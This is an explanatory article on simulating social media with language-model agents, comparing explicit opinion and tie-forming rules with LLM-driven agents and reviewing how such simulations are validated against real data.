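# Social simulation with language-model agents that write posts and form ties

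## What a social simulation consists of

Social simulation uses computer programs to study how people in a group affect one another. The researcher creates simulated people, lets them interact for a number of steps, and then measures features of the group, such as whether it has split into camps or whether a few members get most of the attention. Since 2022, some researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the simulated people. On a simulated social media platform, the simulated users write posts, read each other's posts, and decide whom to follow, answer or repost.

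### Agent-based models

Programs of this kind are agent-based models, in which many individual agents interact and the researcher then measures the resulting group-level pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), the method grew out of work on segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s. The usual example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents live on a grid with some empty squares, and an agent moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Sharply separated neighbourhoods form even when every agent would accept being in a local minority, so segregation in a town doesn't prove that its residents wanted it.

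Researchers use social simulations to find out which individual behaviour produces which group pattern. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, sums this up as "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein also cautions that a rule that grows the right pattern is only a candidate explanation. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern, but draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how any fern grows. Two quite different rules may also fit the group-level data equally well, and choosing between them then requires evidence about individuals, perhaps from a psychology laboratory.

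A model is rule-based when its agents follow explicit rules or equations set by the researcher, with or without random draws. Schelling's agents, for example, follow a simple arithmetic rule. Most models of public opinion are also rule-based. They store each agent's opinion as a number, often between -1 and 1, and use an equation to update it after each encounter. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe that such models have largely left out opinions in the everyday sense, such as a paragraph in which someone argues for something. A language-model agent is a simulated user whose posts and choices come from prompting a language model, so it can read and write such paragraphs.

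### A state and three functions

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, describe a simulated platform with four parts, and their scheme fits rule-based and language-model agents alike. Each user has a state, *a*, which reflects all the exchanges the user has taken part in so far. An update function, *u*, takes the old state and the messages the user has just read and returns a new state. A behaviour function, *b*, takes the state and returns the messages the user sends next; likes and shares count as messages too. Between the users stands the platform function, *r*. It takes everything addressed to a user and returns the list that the user actually sees, after filtering and ranking, and sometimes with advertisements or warning labels added. That list is the feed. One step for one user then looks like this:

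- feed = *r*(incoming messages)
- new state = *u*(old state, feed)
- outgoing messages = *b*(new state)

Suppose a simulated user, Ana, posts that the city should raise bus fares. Her *b* produces this post. Forty messages could reach another user, Ben, at this step, and *r* keeps ten of them. It ranks Ana's post third because several people have reposted it. Ben's *u* adds the post to what he has read and, if the model tracks opinions, shifts his view of bus fares slightly. His *b* then uses this new state to produce a reply objecting to the fare increase. The reply joins the messages addressed to Ana, and *r* determines whether she sees it. If *r* had ranked Ana's post eleventh, Ben would not have seen it or replied, and any effects of his reply would not have occurred.

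The scheme has no separate symbol for the network. Ties (links between two users, such as follows, replies or reposts) can enter it through *b*, which can produce a follow, and through *r*, which can use the list of follows to fill a feed. With separate generation, one process produces the network and another produces the text, so the text cannot change who connects to whom. With coupled generation, one loop produces both posts and ties, and each depends on the earlier history of the other. Some designs fall between the two. In the echo-chamber experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), 100 agents see posts only from their neighbours on a fixed network, but their replies and reposts accumulate as further ties.

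### Inside a language-model agent

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a small platform with 500 language-model agents. Every agent has a persona, a description of a person that the program gives to the model. The personas come from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, and include age, income, education, party, religion and interests. A language model expands each persona into a short biography with a job and hobbies.

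At each step the program picks one user at random. The user's feed holds ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five popular ones from other accounts. A user who is considering a new post also gets ten headlines, drawn at random from a store of 210,000 news items. The program puts the user's biography and the posts or headlines into a prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and asks the model for a decision. The user may write a post, repost something or follow someone, and the program carries out the decision. A run has 10,000 steps.

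The model produces text, so someone has to write code that converts the text into an action. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), agents can post, reply, repost or do nothing. When an agent tries to reply to or repost an invalid target, a parsing rule converts the attempt into an allowed action. A simulation that uses a language model therefore still needs explicit rules. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to document both this step and the one before it, in which the program decides how much of the platform an agent sees, because what agents see may strongly affect how they behave.

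The designer also chooses what an agent remembers, because a language model starts each call afresh and has only the history that the program puts in the prompt. In the 100-agent experiment, the prompt includes the last two rounds. The agents in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) have no record of past exchanges. When a post reaches an agent, the model receives the post, the agent's current stance in words, a description of how stubborn the agent is, and whether the sender is a direct contact. The model returns one of eleven verbal stances, which the program converts back into a number between -1 and 1. Ordinary code determines which agents are active and which posts each one sees.

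In the notation of Münker and colleagues, the language model there performs *b* and *u*, and the programmer has written *r*. In the 100-agent experiment, every agent keeps the same stance on AI regulation throughout, so *u* can add to what an agent has read but cannot change its stance. Both count as simulations with language-model agents, but only the first could show people persuading each other.

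### Where the method came from

Two systems from a group based at Stanford University started this line of work. They ran on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool for people planning a new community on the discussion site Reddit. The designer typed in a goal, some rules and about ten sample members, and GPT-3 generated a thousand more members along with their posts, replies and trolling. When participants were shown one real and one generated conversation, they misidentified the real one 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The tool was meant to help designers think of problems in advance, and its makers said that it did not predict what a community would do. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents with long-term memory into a small game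 town. The program stored each experience as a sentence, scored it for recency, importance and relevance to the moment, and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. From time to time the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories and stored those. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Invitations spread over two days of game time, and five agents turned up at the café. Both projects tested whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a weaker test than whether it matches what real people do.

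Researchers next applied language-model agents to social media. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), they first placed the agents on fixed networks and later also let the model decide how the ties change. *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (2025) is an early example of the second approach. Its agents revise their opinions and rewire their connections, and it uses data from real users as the benchmark.

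### Measuring the network

Once a run has finished, the researcher has a pile of text and a network, and a handful of standard measures describe the network. A very small one is enough to show how they work. Ana, Ben and Carla belong to a blue group; Dov, Eva and Finn belong to a red one. Everybody has a tie to both other members of their own group, and one further tie joins Carla to Dov. That makes seven ties, six within groups and one across. (Follows on a real platform run in one direction, and most of these measures have versions for that. The example ignores direction.)

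Homophily is the tendency of ties to join similar users. Its simplest measure is the E-I (external-internal) index, which is the number of cross-group ties minus the number of within-group ties, divided by the total number of ties. It ranges from -1 when every tie is within a group to +1 when every tie is between groups. With one cross-group tie and six within-group ties, the index is (1 - 6) / 7, or -0.71. Larooij and Törnberg's platform averaged -0.84 over five runs, which means about 92% of follows were within a group.

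The index can mislead when groups differ in size. If blue users account for nine-tenths of all tie ends and ties form at random, 82% of ties will fall within a group and the index will be -0.64, although nobody prefers their own side. Assortativity corrects for this. It compares the share of ties within groups with the share expected by chance, given how many ties each user has, and rescales the difference so that 0 means chance and 1 means every tie is within a group. The random network above scores 0. In the six-user network, the two groups have equally many tie ends, so chance would put half the ties within groups, and assortativity is (6/7 - 1/2) / (1 - 1/2), or 0.71.

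Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into groups with few ties between them. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such measures, gives a formula with the same comparison with chance but without the rescaling. For the six users it comes to 6/7 - 1/2, or 0.36; with everyone in a single group it would be 0. In practice, though, the groups often come from an algorithm that finds clusters in the network without using data on anyone's politics. A high modularity could therefore reflect football clubs as easily as political parties. Larooij and Törnberg checked this for their own network by colouring the clusters by party, and found that the clusters closely matched the parties.

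A user's clustering score is the share of pairs among their contacts that are tied to each other. Ana's two contacts, Ben and Carla, are tied, so her score is 1. Carla has three contacts, which make three possible pairs, and only Ana and Ben are tied, so her score is 1/3. The average over all six users is 0.78.

Path length is the smallest number of ties needed to get from one user to another, averaged over all pairs. Ana is one tie from Ben and three from Eva, through Carla and Dov, and the average for the network is 1.8. Without the tie between Carla and Dov, no route would connect the groups. Wang and colleagues describe the same average for chains of reposts and call it structural virality. An original post with four direct reposts scores 1.6. If each user had instead reposted from the one before, the five posts would form a line and score 2.

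The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures inequality from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one holds everything). Suppose four users have 1, 1, 1 and 7 followers. If each user is compared with all four, themselves included, the average gap is 2.25. Dividing this by 5, which is twice the average number of followers, gives a coefficient of 0.45. If one user had all ten followers, it would be 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of users grows. Larooij and Törnberg report 0.83 for followers, with the top tenth of users holding roughly three-quarters or more of them, and 0.94 for reposts.

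### Four views of the method

Researchers disagree about what they can learn about real people from simulation results. Some favour explicit rules because anyone can read, vary and switch off the mechanism. In bounded-confidence models, for example, agents influence each other only if their opinions are already close. Others, including Larooij and Törnberg, argue that what people share and whom they follow affect each other, so a simulation has to produce both together and needs language models to do it. Sceptics reply that a language-model agent may be repeating patterns from its training text, so a group pattern that seems to arise from interaction could already have been in the model. Münker and colleagues, who tested imitations of real users of X in English and German, would accept a simulation only after its makers have checked each component against real data from the same setting.

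## The case for explicit rules of interaction

Some researchers who simulate social media want every interaction to follow a rule that anyone can read. The rule determines who meets whom, how an encounter affects each side, and when a tie breaks. If the simulated network splits into camps, the researcher can change one number in the rule and run the program again to see whether the network still splits. When a language model decides whom to follow, there is no such number to change. These researchers either avoid language models or use one only to write the posts, after a rule has fixed the ties.

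### A rule for changing opinions

The standard example is a bounded-confidence model that dates from 2000. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, set it out in a paper prompted by changes in European farming, where farmers were deciding whether to adopt environmentally friendly practices. New work still starts from it, including *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (2026). Each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the program picks two agents at random, with opinions *x* and *x′*. If the gap between them is smaller than a threshold *d*, both agents move towards each other by a fraction *μ* of the gap:

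- new *x* = *x* + *μ*(*x′* − *x*)
- new *x′* = *x′* + *μ*(*x* − *x′*)

If the gap is *d* or more, neither opinion changes. The fraction *μ* is at most 0.5, and at 0.5 both agents move to the midpoint between their opinions.

Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.3. The gap of 0.4 is below the threshold, so each moves toward the other by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Ana ends at 0.32 and Ben at 0.48. If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.3 and keeps the same starting opinions, neither opinion changes, however often the two meet.

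The behavior of a large population is hard to guess from these two lines. Weisbuch and colleagues ran 250 simulations of 1,000 agents for each threshold. With thresholds above about 0.3, the agents gathered in one cluster near the average opinion. Lower thresholds left several clusters, roughly 1/(2*d*) rounded down, so a threshold of 0.2 gives two clusters and a threshold of 0.1 gives five. Opinions began evenly spread, so a chain of agents with similar views connected any two agents, and these chains broke only as agents moved into clusters.

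The same paper shows what a researcher can do with a rule this simple. In one run, 192 agents had a threshold of 0.2 and eight had a threshold of 0.4. At first the narrow-minded majority formed two clusters, at about 0.35 and 0.75, as the formula predicts for their threshold. But the eight open-minded agents kept talking to both clusters and slowly drew them together. The clusters merged once the gap between them fell below 0.2, after an average of 60 encounters per agent. Another experiment kept the two equations but put the agents on a square grid, where each could talk only to its four neighbours. With a threshold of 0.3, most agents still agreed, but a few isolated ones kept extreme opinions because none of their neighbours had opinions close enough to theirs to persuade them.

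### A rule for changing ties

On the grid, agents keep the same neighbours throughout. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, built a model in which agents also change whom they follow. Most of their experiments use 100 users with 400 follows between them, and opinions run from -1 to 1. One step goes like this:

1. The program picks a user at random and shows them the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow. Each message carries the opinion of its original author as a number.
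2. Messages within a set distance of the user's own opinion, the tolerance, count as agreeable. The user's opinion moves by a fraction *μ* of the average gap between it and the agreeable messages.
3. With probability *p* the user reposts an agreeable message. Otherwise the user posts their own opinion.
4. With probability *q* the user picks a disagreeable message, unfollows the account that posted or reposted it, and follows another account instead.

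Suppose Eva's opinion is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.5. Her screen shows messages with values 0.3, 0.4 and -0.8. The first two are within her tolerance, at an average distance of 0.25, so her opinion moves by half of that, to 0.225. She may then unfollow whoever passed on the -0.8 message. If she does, her screen will show messages from a different set of accounts the next time the program picks her. Posts and ties therefore already affect each other in this model, even though a post is only a number.

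The researchers switched off influence and unfollowing in turn, with the tolerance at 0.4, a value that usually produces two camps. With influence alone, the network kept its shape and opinions took a long time to diverge. With unfollowing alone, opinions stayed fixed while like-minded users gradually found each other, and the network could take a very long time to separate. With both switched on, separate and internally uniform camps formed much sooner. To measure the difference, they ran 200 simulations for each combination of *μ* and *q*, with a limit of 100,000 steps per run. Once both values were above 0.1, echo chambers appeared in a fraction of the time.

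They also varied whether a user picked the new account at random, chose the author of a reposted message, or followed a recommendation of someone who had recently posted agreeable messages. All three methods led to about the same number of camps, so the selective unfollowing produces the split. However, recommendations more than doubled the speed of separation, while choosing reposted authors doubled the number of closed triangles of follows and gave a few users very large followings.

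The comparison with real data is less convincing than these experiments. Sasahara and colleagues used a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted each other before the 2010 US midterm elections. If left to run, their model removes every tie between people who disagree, but the real network still had some. They stopped the simulation when it was as segregated as the real network, so the match in segregation is no evidence for the model. The simulated network also had a similar share of closed triangles and a similar two-peaked distribution of distances between opinions, which the stopping rule did not guarantee. But this version of the model used random replacement, which cannot reproduce the very unequal followings on a real platform.

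### Random models with readable rules

Most rule-based models are random, as language models are, although people sometimes assume they are deterministic. Sasahara's program randomly picks the user, the message to repost and the account to drop. In the model of Weisbuch and colleagues, the random choice of who meets first can decide which agent ends up isolated. For example, three agents might start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.25 and a *μ* of 0.3. If the first two meet first, they move to 0.26 and 0.34. The third agent is then 0.26 away from the nearest opinion, which is beyond the threshold, so no agent will ever influence it again. If the last two meet first, the agent at 0.2 is isolated instead. The formula for the number of clusters therefore describes what usually happens in large populations, and Weisbuch and colleagues note that one can often construct a sequence of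 meetings that contradicts it.

Some rule-based models use no random draws once the starting opinions are set. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, which Starnini and colleagues describe next to the one above, all agents update simultaneously, and each adopts the average of all opinions within the threshold, including its own. On every run, the same three agents move to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and one step later all of them are at 0.4.

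Supporters of explicit rules value being able to see exactly what the rule is. Starnini and colleagues give the example of contrarians, agents who go against others, which appear in many opinion models. A 2013 paper by Masuda tests three versions of them. In the first, contrarians oppose conformists but agree with each other; in the second, they agree with conformists but oppose each other; and in the third, they oppose everybody. Anyone who reads the rules can tell these versions apart. A researcher who writes "you are a contrarian" in a persona hasn't specified which version the language model should produce, and may never find out which one it did produce or whether it was the same for every agent.

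An explicit rule also lets the researcher change one parameter while holding the rest constant, and it makes runs easier to repeat. Repeated runs are needed because a random model's results vary, and the researcher wants to know how often each result occurs. Sasahara's 200 runs of up to 100,000 steps come to as many as 20 million user turns for a single combination of *μ* and *q*. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic, but if each turn were a call to a language model, that one combination could cost $2,000 even at a hundredth of a cent per call. Wang and colleagues see repetition as a difficulty for language-model agents on large networks, since the agents' behaviour is more uncertain and each run takes more time and computing power. They still consider such agents suitable where a study can tolerate variation in individual behaviour.

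Researchers sometimes try to remove the randomness from a language model by setting its temperature to 0. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, selecting each from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature controls how often it selects an unlikely candidate, and at 0 it always selects the most probable one. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, use this setting and write that it "makes the model deterministic". The output can still vary when the model runs on a company's servers, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal candidates is selected.

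Even if the text comes out identical every time, the researcher still has no explicit rule. The reply doesn't show how far apart Ana and Ben would have to be before Ben stopped listening. The researcher also still can't change one thing alone. Editing Ben's persona from "conservative" to "very conservative" may shift his opinions, but it may also change his politeness, the length of his posts and his willingness to follow strangers. Each call costs as much as before. A temperature of 0 also removes the variation between runs, unless the program draws something else at random, such as the order in which users act. In a rule-based model, the researcher can repeat a run exactly by fixing the seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws, and can then run the same sequence with one parameter changed.

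### Choosing control over realism

Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, considered using language-model agents to study recommendation algorithms but decided against it. They wanted to help people who run servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent communities. Some of these communities are considering an algorithmic feed, but their operators have no safe way to test one. The researchers compared how the network changes when the algorithm is introduced early or late in a community's life.

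One reason for the decision was cost. Koley and Digrajkar estimate that 18 settings with 100 language-model agents would cost about $50,000, based on their figure of roughly $1,000 for the 25-agent town in *Generative Agents*. This objection has weakened because far cheaper models have appeared since that project. The other reason, which cheaper models do not address, was control. They argue that changing a prompt to make agents explore more also changes their other behaviour unpredictably, so an experiment would not isolate the effect of exploration.

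Their agents have preferences over 30 topics. At each step a casual user posts with probability 0.05 and an enthusiast with probability 0.20, and a post covers roughly the topics its author likes. A user who comes across another user follows them with a probability that depends on how similar their interests are and how much they have interacted, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *z* = −1 + 2 × similarity + interaction
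- probability of following = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Two users who have never interacted and share no interests have a 27% chance of forming a tie when one discovers the other. The chance rises to 73% if their interests are identical, and to 88% with full interaction as well. The recommender is a graph attention network, a neural network that learns from past interactions which posts to suggest to whom. Its suggestions affect what users see and therefore whom they follow, and the program retrains it every five steps on data that includes the new follows.

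The main result is that transitivity, a clustering score for the whole network, was 0.27 when recommendations started at step 10 and 0.24 when they started at step 40. (These figures come from the discussion; the abstract reads as though the early start lowered transitivity.) Content was about 9% more diverse with the late start, and engagement differed by less than 8%. Koley and Digrajkar explain that early recommendations show users content similar to what they already like, which introduces them to similar users before they have had time to meet anyone else. With the late start, users have already formed ties across groups on their own, and these ties last.

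They then used matched seeds to divide the effect among its causes. They attribute 58% of it to the ties that formed before the recommendations began, 27% to the greater diversity of content by that time, and 15% to the algorithm having had less time to act. The last cause may matter more than 15%, because each run had only 50 steps. The algorithm was active for 40 of them in one condition and 10 in the other, and in longer test runs the network did not settle until about step 80. The effect shrinks as the network grows, from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000. With 10,000 users it was 5%, but the three runs at that size were too few to distinguish it from chance. The paper presents its percentages as illustrations, not as forecasts for a real server.

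The recommender in this framework is a neural network, so researchers can't look up its reasons, just as they can't look up a language model's. But it is clearly separated from the rest of the model, so Koley and Digrajkar could replace it with a simple ranking by shared interests. The timing effect was then 9% instead of 10%, so it does not depend on the neural network. They also switched off the preference for similar users, and most of the clustering disappeared. The best argument for explicit rules is that a researcher who finds a pattern can remove the suspected cause in this way and leave the rest of the model intact.

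### Rules for the network, a language model for the words

Many purposes require posts that people can read. Someone testing bot-detection software, for example, cannot use numbers between -1 and 1. One solution is to build the network with rules and then have a language model write the text.

*Simulating Conversations on Social Media with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Jeon, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system called network-simulator. The first stage, an agent-based model without any text, produces the skeleton of a conversation, which records who interacts with whom, what kind of interaction it is, and where each agent stands on the topic. One entry might state that Ben, who opposes the fare increase, replies to Ana, who supports it. The second stage turns each entry into a prompt, and a language model writes the post. Ana keeps the stance that the first stage gave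 her, even if Ben's reply is unusually persuasive.

Jeon and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with human ones, using measures of style and others computed with language models. The simulated conversations resembled human ones in several respects but differed in how predictable the wording was. The researchers also varied whether the conversation was about true or false information, and discussions of false information had a more negative overall tone.

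Ng and Carley use an engine called SynSM, which makes a similar division. Their scenario is a fictional song contest won by Oliver, a singer who comes from one country and represents another. They wrote 169 agents by hand, giving each a community, a stance towards Oliver, a few standard messages, and limits on its activity, such as three to ten posts and two to five reposts per run. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, expanded these into 45,745 agents. A rule first picks the accounts each agent will interact with. The language model then receives the persona and the chosen partners and writes the posts. The run produced 77,037 posts.

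Ng and Carley call SynSM's rule for forming ties preferential attachment. In network science, this term usually means that new ties go to users who already have many, but SynSM's agents attach to others in the same community or with the same messages. The researchers therefore built the separate clusters into the network, so the clusters are not a finding about how people group themselves.

The evaluation used statistics from about 200 million X users and 5 billion posts. The simulated network was star-shaped with distinct clusters, so it looked more like the network around a real bot than the one around a real person, but its numerical measures matched neither. The simulated posts were even less realistic. Real people used about 3.1 positive and 1.6 negative words per post, while the simulated users used hardly any of either and never swore. They also used almost four times as many hashtags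 as real people and nearly twice as many first-person pronouns.

Because the network and the text are separate, Ng and Carley could try to fix each without changing the other. For the network, they had 30% of interactions go to a community leader and 10% to a random agent. The network diagram then looked more like a real one, with overlapping communities, but the measures still differed. For the text, they added sample posts to the prompt, which raised the number of negative words per post from 0.01 to 0.58 and positive words from 0.003 to 0.53. Both remained far below the human figures. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model when it came out in 2025, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models.

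### Posts without a network, and threads from an outline

Other projects generate social media text that researchers hope to publish in place of real data, because platforms restrict access to their data and researchers often aren't allowed to share what they have collected. In *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025) gave language models real posts as examples and asked for new ones in the same style. The examples came from discussions of the 2022 US midterm elections and from Dutch influencers, and covered six platforms. The project deliberately leaves out who wrote each post, who responded to it and when, so the result contains no network from which to compute modularity or find out who follows whom.

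The loss shows up even in the text. Hashtags connect posts to one another, and in most of the tests GPT-4o produced too few of them. Tari and colleagues suggest that this is because the model writes its outputs in sequence without linking them. Its imitations of Twitter posts about the elections were also less often negative, at 23% compared with 38% in the real sample. Such a dataset may be good enough for studying vocabulary or topics once these biases are corrected, but it cannot support a claim about interaction.

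*Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* (Balog, Radlinski and colleagues, 2024) uses an outline to set who replies to whom within a single discussion. When the language model wrote a whole thread at once, it often got the reply structure wrong, for instance by having someone reply to a post that did not exist. The model therefore writes the outline first, called a scaffold, in which each line gives a post's author, the post it answers and a one-sentence summary. A program then goes through the lines in order and asks the model to write each post in full, showing it the chain of earlier posts being answered. The share of threads with a valid structure rose from 66% to 95% for Reddit-style threads and from about 55% to 75% for discussions between Wikipedia editors.

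A scaffold resembles the first stage of network-simulator, since the structure is complete before anyone writes the posts. But a language model also produces the scaffold's structure, so there is no rule to inspect when the structure is wrong. Real Wikipedia threads had about 13 posts by four people, who kept coming back to answer each other. The scaffolded threads, produced with the older model PaLM 2, had about 12 posts by eight people, so they were nearly the right length but lost much of the back-and-forth. With explicit rules, a researcher could have set and adjusted the chance that an earlier participant returns.

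### What a number leaves out

Supporters of explicit rules can also cite an experiment with language-model agents. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* describes a simulated network with profiles and opinions based on real conversations about the 2022 Italian election. The agents wrote coherent posts and formed a realistic-looking network, but their opinions changed in much the same way as in traditional mathematical models. If an equation gives the same result, a researcher who only wants to track opinions has little reason to generate posts. Changing the simulation's settings also made no significant difference, which makes it hard to learn from the simulation by varying one thing at a time.

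Supporters of explicit rules acknowledge that the approach can sacrifice realism. Koley and Digrajkar say they gave up behavioural realism to gain experimental control. Their agents can like a topic but can't make a point about it. In Sasahara's model, a post that states "night buses will stop unless fares go up" and a post that calls opponents of the increase freeloaders could both have the value 0.6, and would then affect any given reader in the same way. On a real platform, a reader might reply to the first and unfollow whoever wrote the second. A model that stores only the 0.6 can't represent that difference. To include it, a researcher has to decide in advance that rudeness matters, measure it and write another rule.

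Explicit rules can also build in more of the result than they seem to. Users in Sasahara's model unfollow accounts because they disagree with them, and the researchers report that any influence combined with any unfollowing always produces separate camps, unless a camp is too small to supply enough accounts to follow. The simulation's contribution is to show how fast the camps form and which conditions speed this up. Data about people are needed to tell whether they really unfollow in this way. The model also leaves out other reactions the paper mentions, such as being pushed further away by an opposing view, and adding these might change the outcome.

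A language model can add the text of the posts afterwards, but by then the text can't affect the ties. In network-simulator, for example, Ana will answer Ben if the skeleton has her reply next, even if he has just written something so insulting that a real person would have stopped following him.

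## The case against treating simulated users as people

Sceptics argue that fluent posts can make a simulation look right when it is wrong, and that using a language model also makes errors harder to find. They accept that a language-model agent can make a point, express offence or answer an argument, which an agent whose opinion is stored as a number such as 0.6 cannot do. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give the fullest version of the sceptics' argument in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Validation means checking a simulation against data about real people.

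### A problem older than language models

Larooij and Törnberg begin with rule-based models, which never became a mainstream method in social science. Critics said that the agents were too simple to stand for people and that the models rarely rested on data. Modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, and they built each model for a single purpose, which made results hard to compare. Researchers almost never managed to replicate published models, and some findings turned out to be software bugs. A model with many adjustable settings can also fit nearly anything. During the 2010s, interest moved to the analysis of real digital data. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, see the current enthusiasm as the latest of many hopes for a science with universal laws of social life.

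Using language models seems to address the complaint about simple agents, but it makes a simulation harder to tie to data. Nobody can trace why a particular prompt produced a particular reply, and the same prompt can produce different replies. An agent that plays a member of a social group often acts out an exaggerated stereotype. Researchers often want to simulate situations unlike those in the training text, such as a platform that nobody has built yet, and in those situations the output may become erratic. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend the method but acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can change the output a great deal.

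Sceptics such as Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by its operational validity, which requires its output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose rather than a perfect copy of society. For example, a simulation that tests whether a new ranking of posts would reduce hostility between two parties has to reproduce accurately how people reply, repost and follow after they see a post. It hardly matters whether the agents' sentences are as long as human sentences, unless the ranking takes sentence length into account. Larooij and Törnberg therefore look for evidence that is relevant to the purpose, comes from real people and stays consistent over several runs.

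### How 35 studies checked themselves

Larooij and Törnberg searched the database Scopus in March 2025, followed up references, and ended up with 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact in order to reproduce human social behaviour. They then recorded how each paper validated its simulation. Some papers had more than one main method:

- 14 compared the results with a well-known social pattern, such as echo chambers, without using a particular dataset.
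- 12 asked researchers, paid online workers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed human.
- 12 compared the results with data from people, such as posts on Twitter or the outcomes of earlier experiments.

Fifteen of the 35 papers Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used only subjective checks. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the two reviewers consider progress over older agent-based models. One person classified all the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

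Believability is weak evidence because untrained people are bad at telling human text from machine text. In the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) add that a researcher can easily design a test that poor output will pass. Judges who have to guess the origin of a single text will miss differences they might notice with a human text beside it. Statistical comparisons show that the agents' posts tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Some teams used GPT-4 instead of human judges, but language models tend to favour their own output.

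Even if every judge thought humans had written the posts, this would be evidence only about the writing. Most researchers who simulate a platform want to know about ties, exposure and reposting, and agents can write convincing posts while the pattern of who follows whom is completely wrong.

Most of the 35 papers also report a single run, even though language models' output is random. Cost is one reason. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At OpenAI's prices of June 2025, a run cost $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, costing $5,000 or $100,000. The review gives half a million dollars for the larger figure, which doesn't follow from its own prices. The example allows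 only 100 tokens of input per call, which is too little for a feed of ten posts, so a realistic simulation would cost more at the same prices.

### A pattern without a readable rule

Larooij and Törnberg say that an agent-based model can contribute to social science in two ways. It can match real data closely enough to support conclusions about a particular place or platform. Or it can be so simple that the model itself is the explanation, like Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't describe any real city. Language-model simulations may do neither, since researchers have not yet shown that they match real data, and the agents' behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

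On Larooij and Törnberg's own platform, most follows stayed within a party, but it is hard to tell why. Suppose that Ana and Ben are both Democrats and that Ana's agent follows Ben's. The language model may have produced this follow because Ben's posts suit Ana's interests, because it applied a stereotype of how Democrats behave, or because it repeated a pattern from the many articles that describe partisans following their own side. If the reason is Ana's interests, the partisan split might shrink when the conversation turns to gardening, whereas a split caused by the stereotype is a fact about the language model and may have nothing to do with voters. Epstein's candidate explanations were at least rules that someone could write down, but nobody can write down the rule behind these follows.

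Researchers can still change what the model sees. When Larooij and Törnberg removed biographies from the prompts about whom to follow, homophily barely changed, so the agents did not need biographies to follow users who shared their politics. But the posts could still reveal a user's politics, and the test can't distinguish between the three explanations for Ana's follow.

Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" for cases where a model matches human behaviour on the surface but through a process unlike a human one. In studies of personality, language models reproduced the broad patterns but did worse on individual questions, and their personality traits were much more strongly correlated than people's. Anthis and colleagues argue that this matters less in fields such as macroeconomics, which don't need a detailed account of individual minds. That argument would support using a simulation to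 forecast how far a network will split, but not to explain why it splits, which is usually what the researcher wants to learn.

### When the model has read the theory

The training text of a language model includes a great deal of social science, so a simulation that produces echo chambers may be repeating published findings about them. This problem, known as data leakage, is most serious when researchers check a simulation by comparing it with a well-known pattern, which is the most common method in the review. If the agents form camps and the researcher cites earlier studies of camps as confirmation, the model may have been trained on those same studies.

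Christopher Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to an experiment with the naming game. Two agents each choose a name, succeed if their choices match, and then move on to new partners. The instructions do not mention a larger group, yet whole populations of language-model agents came to agree on one name. Barrie and Törnberg gave the instructions to a language model and asked it what they resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. The model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice, and predicted rapid agreement. Barrie and Törnberg suggest that the agents might simply have reproduced an outcome they had already learned.

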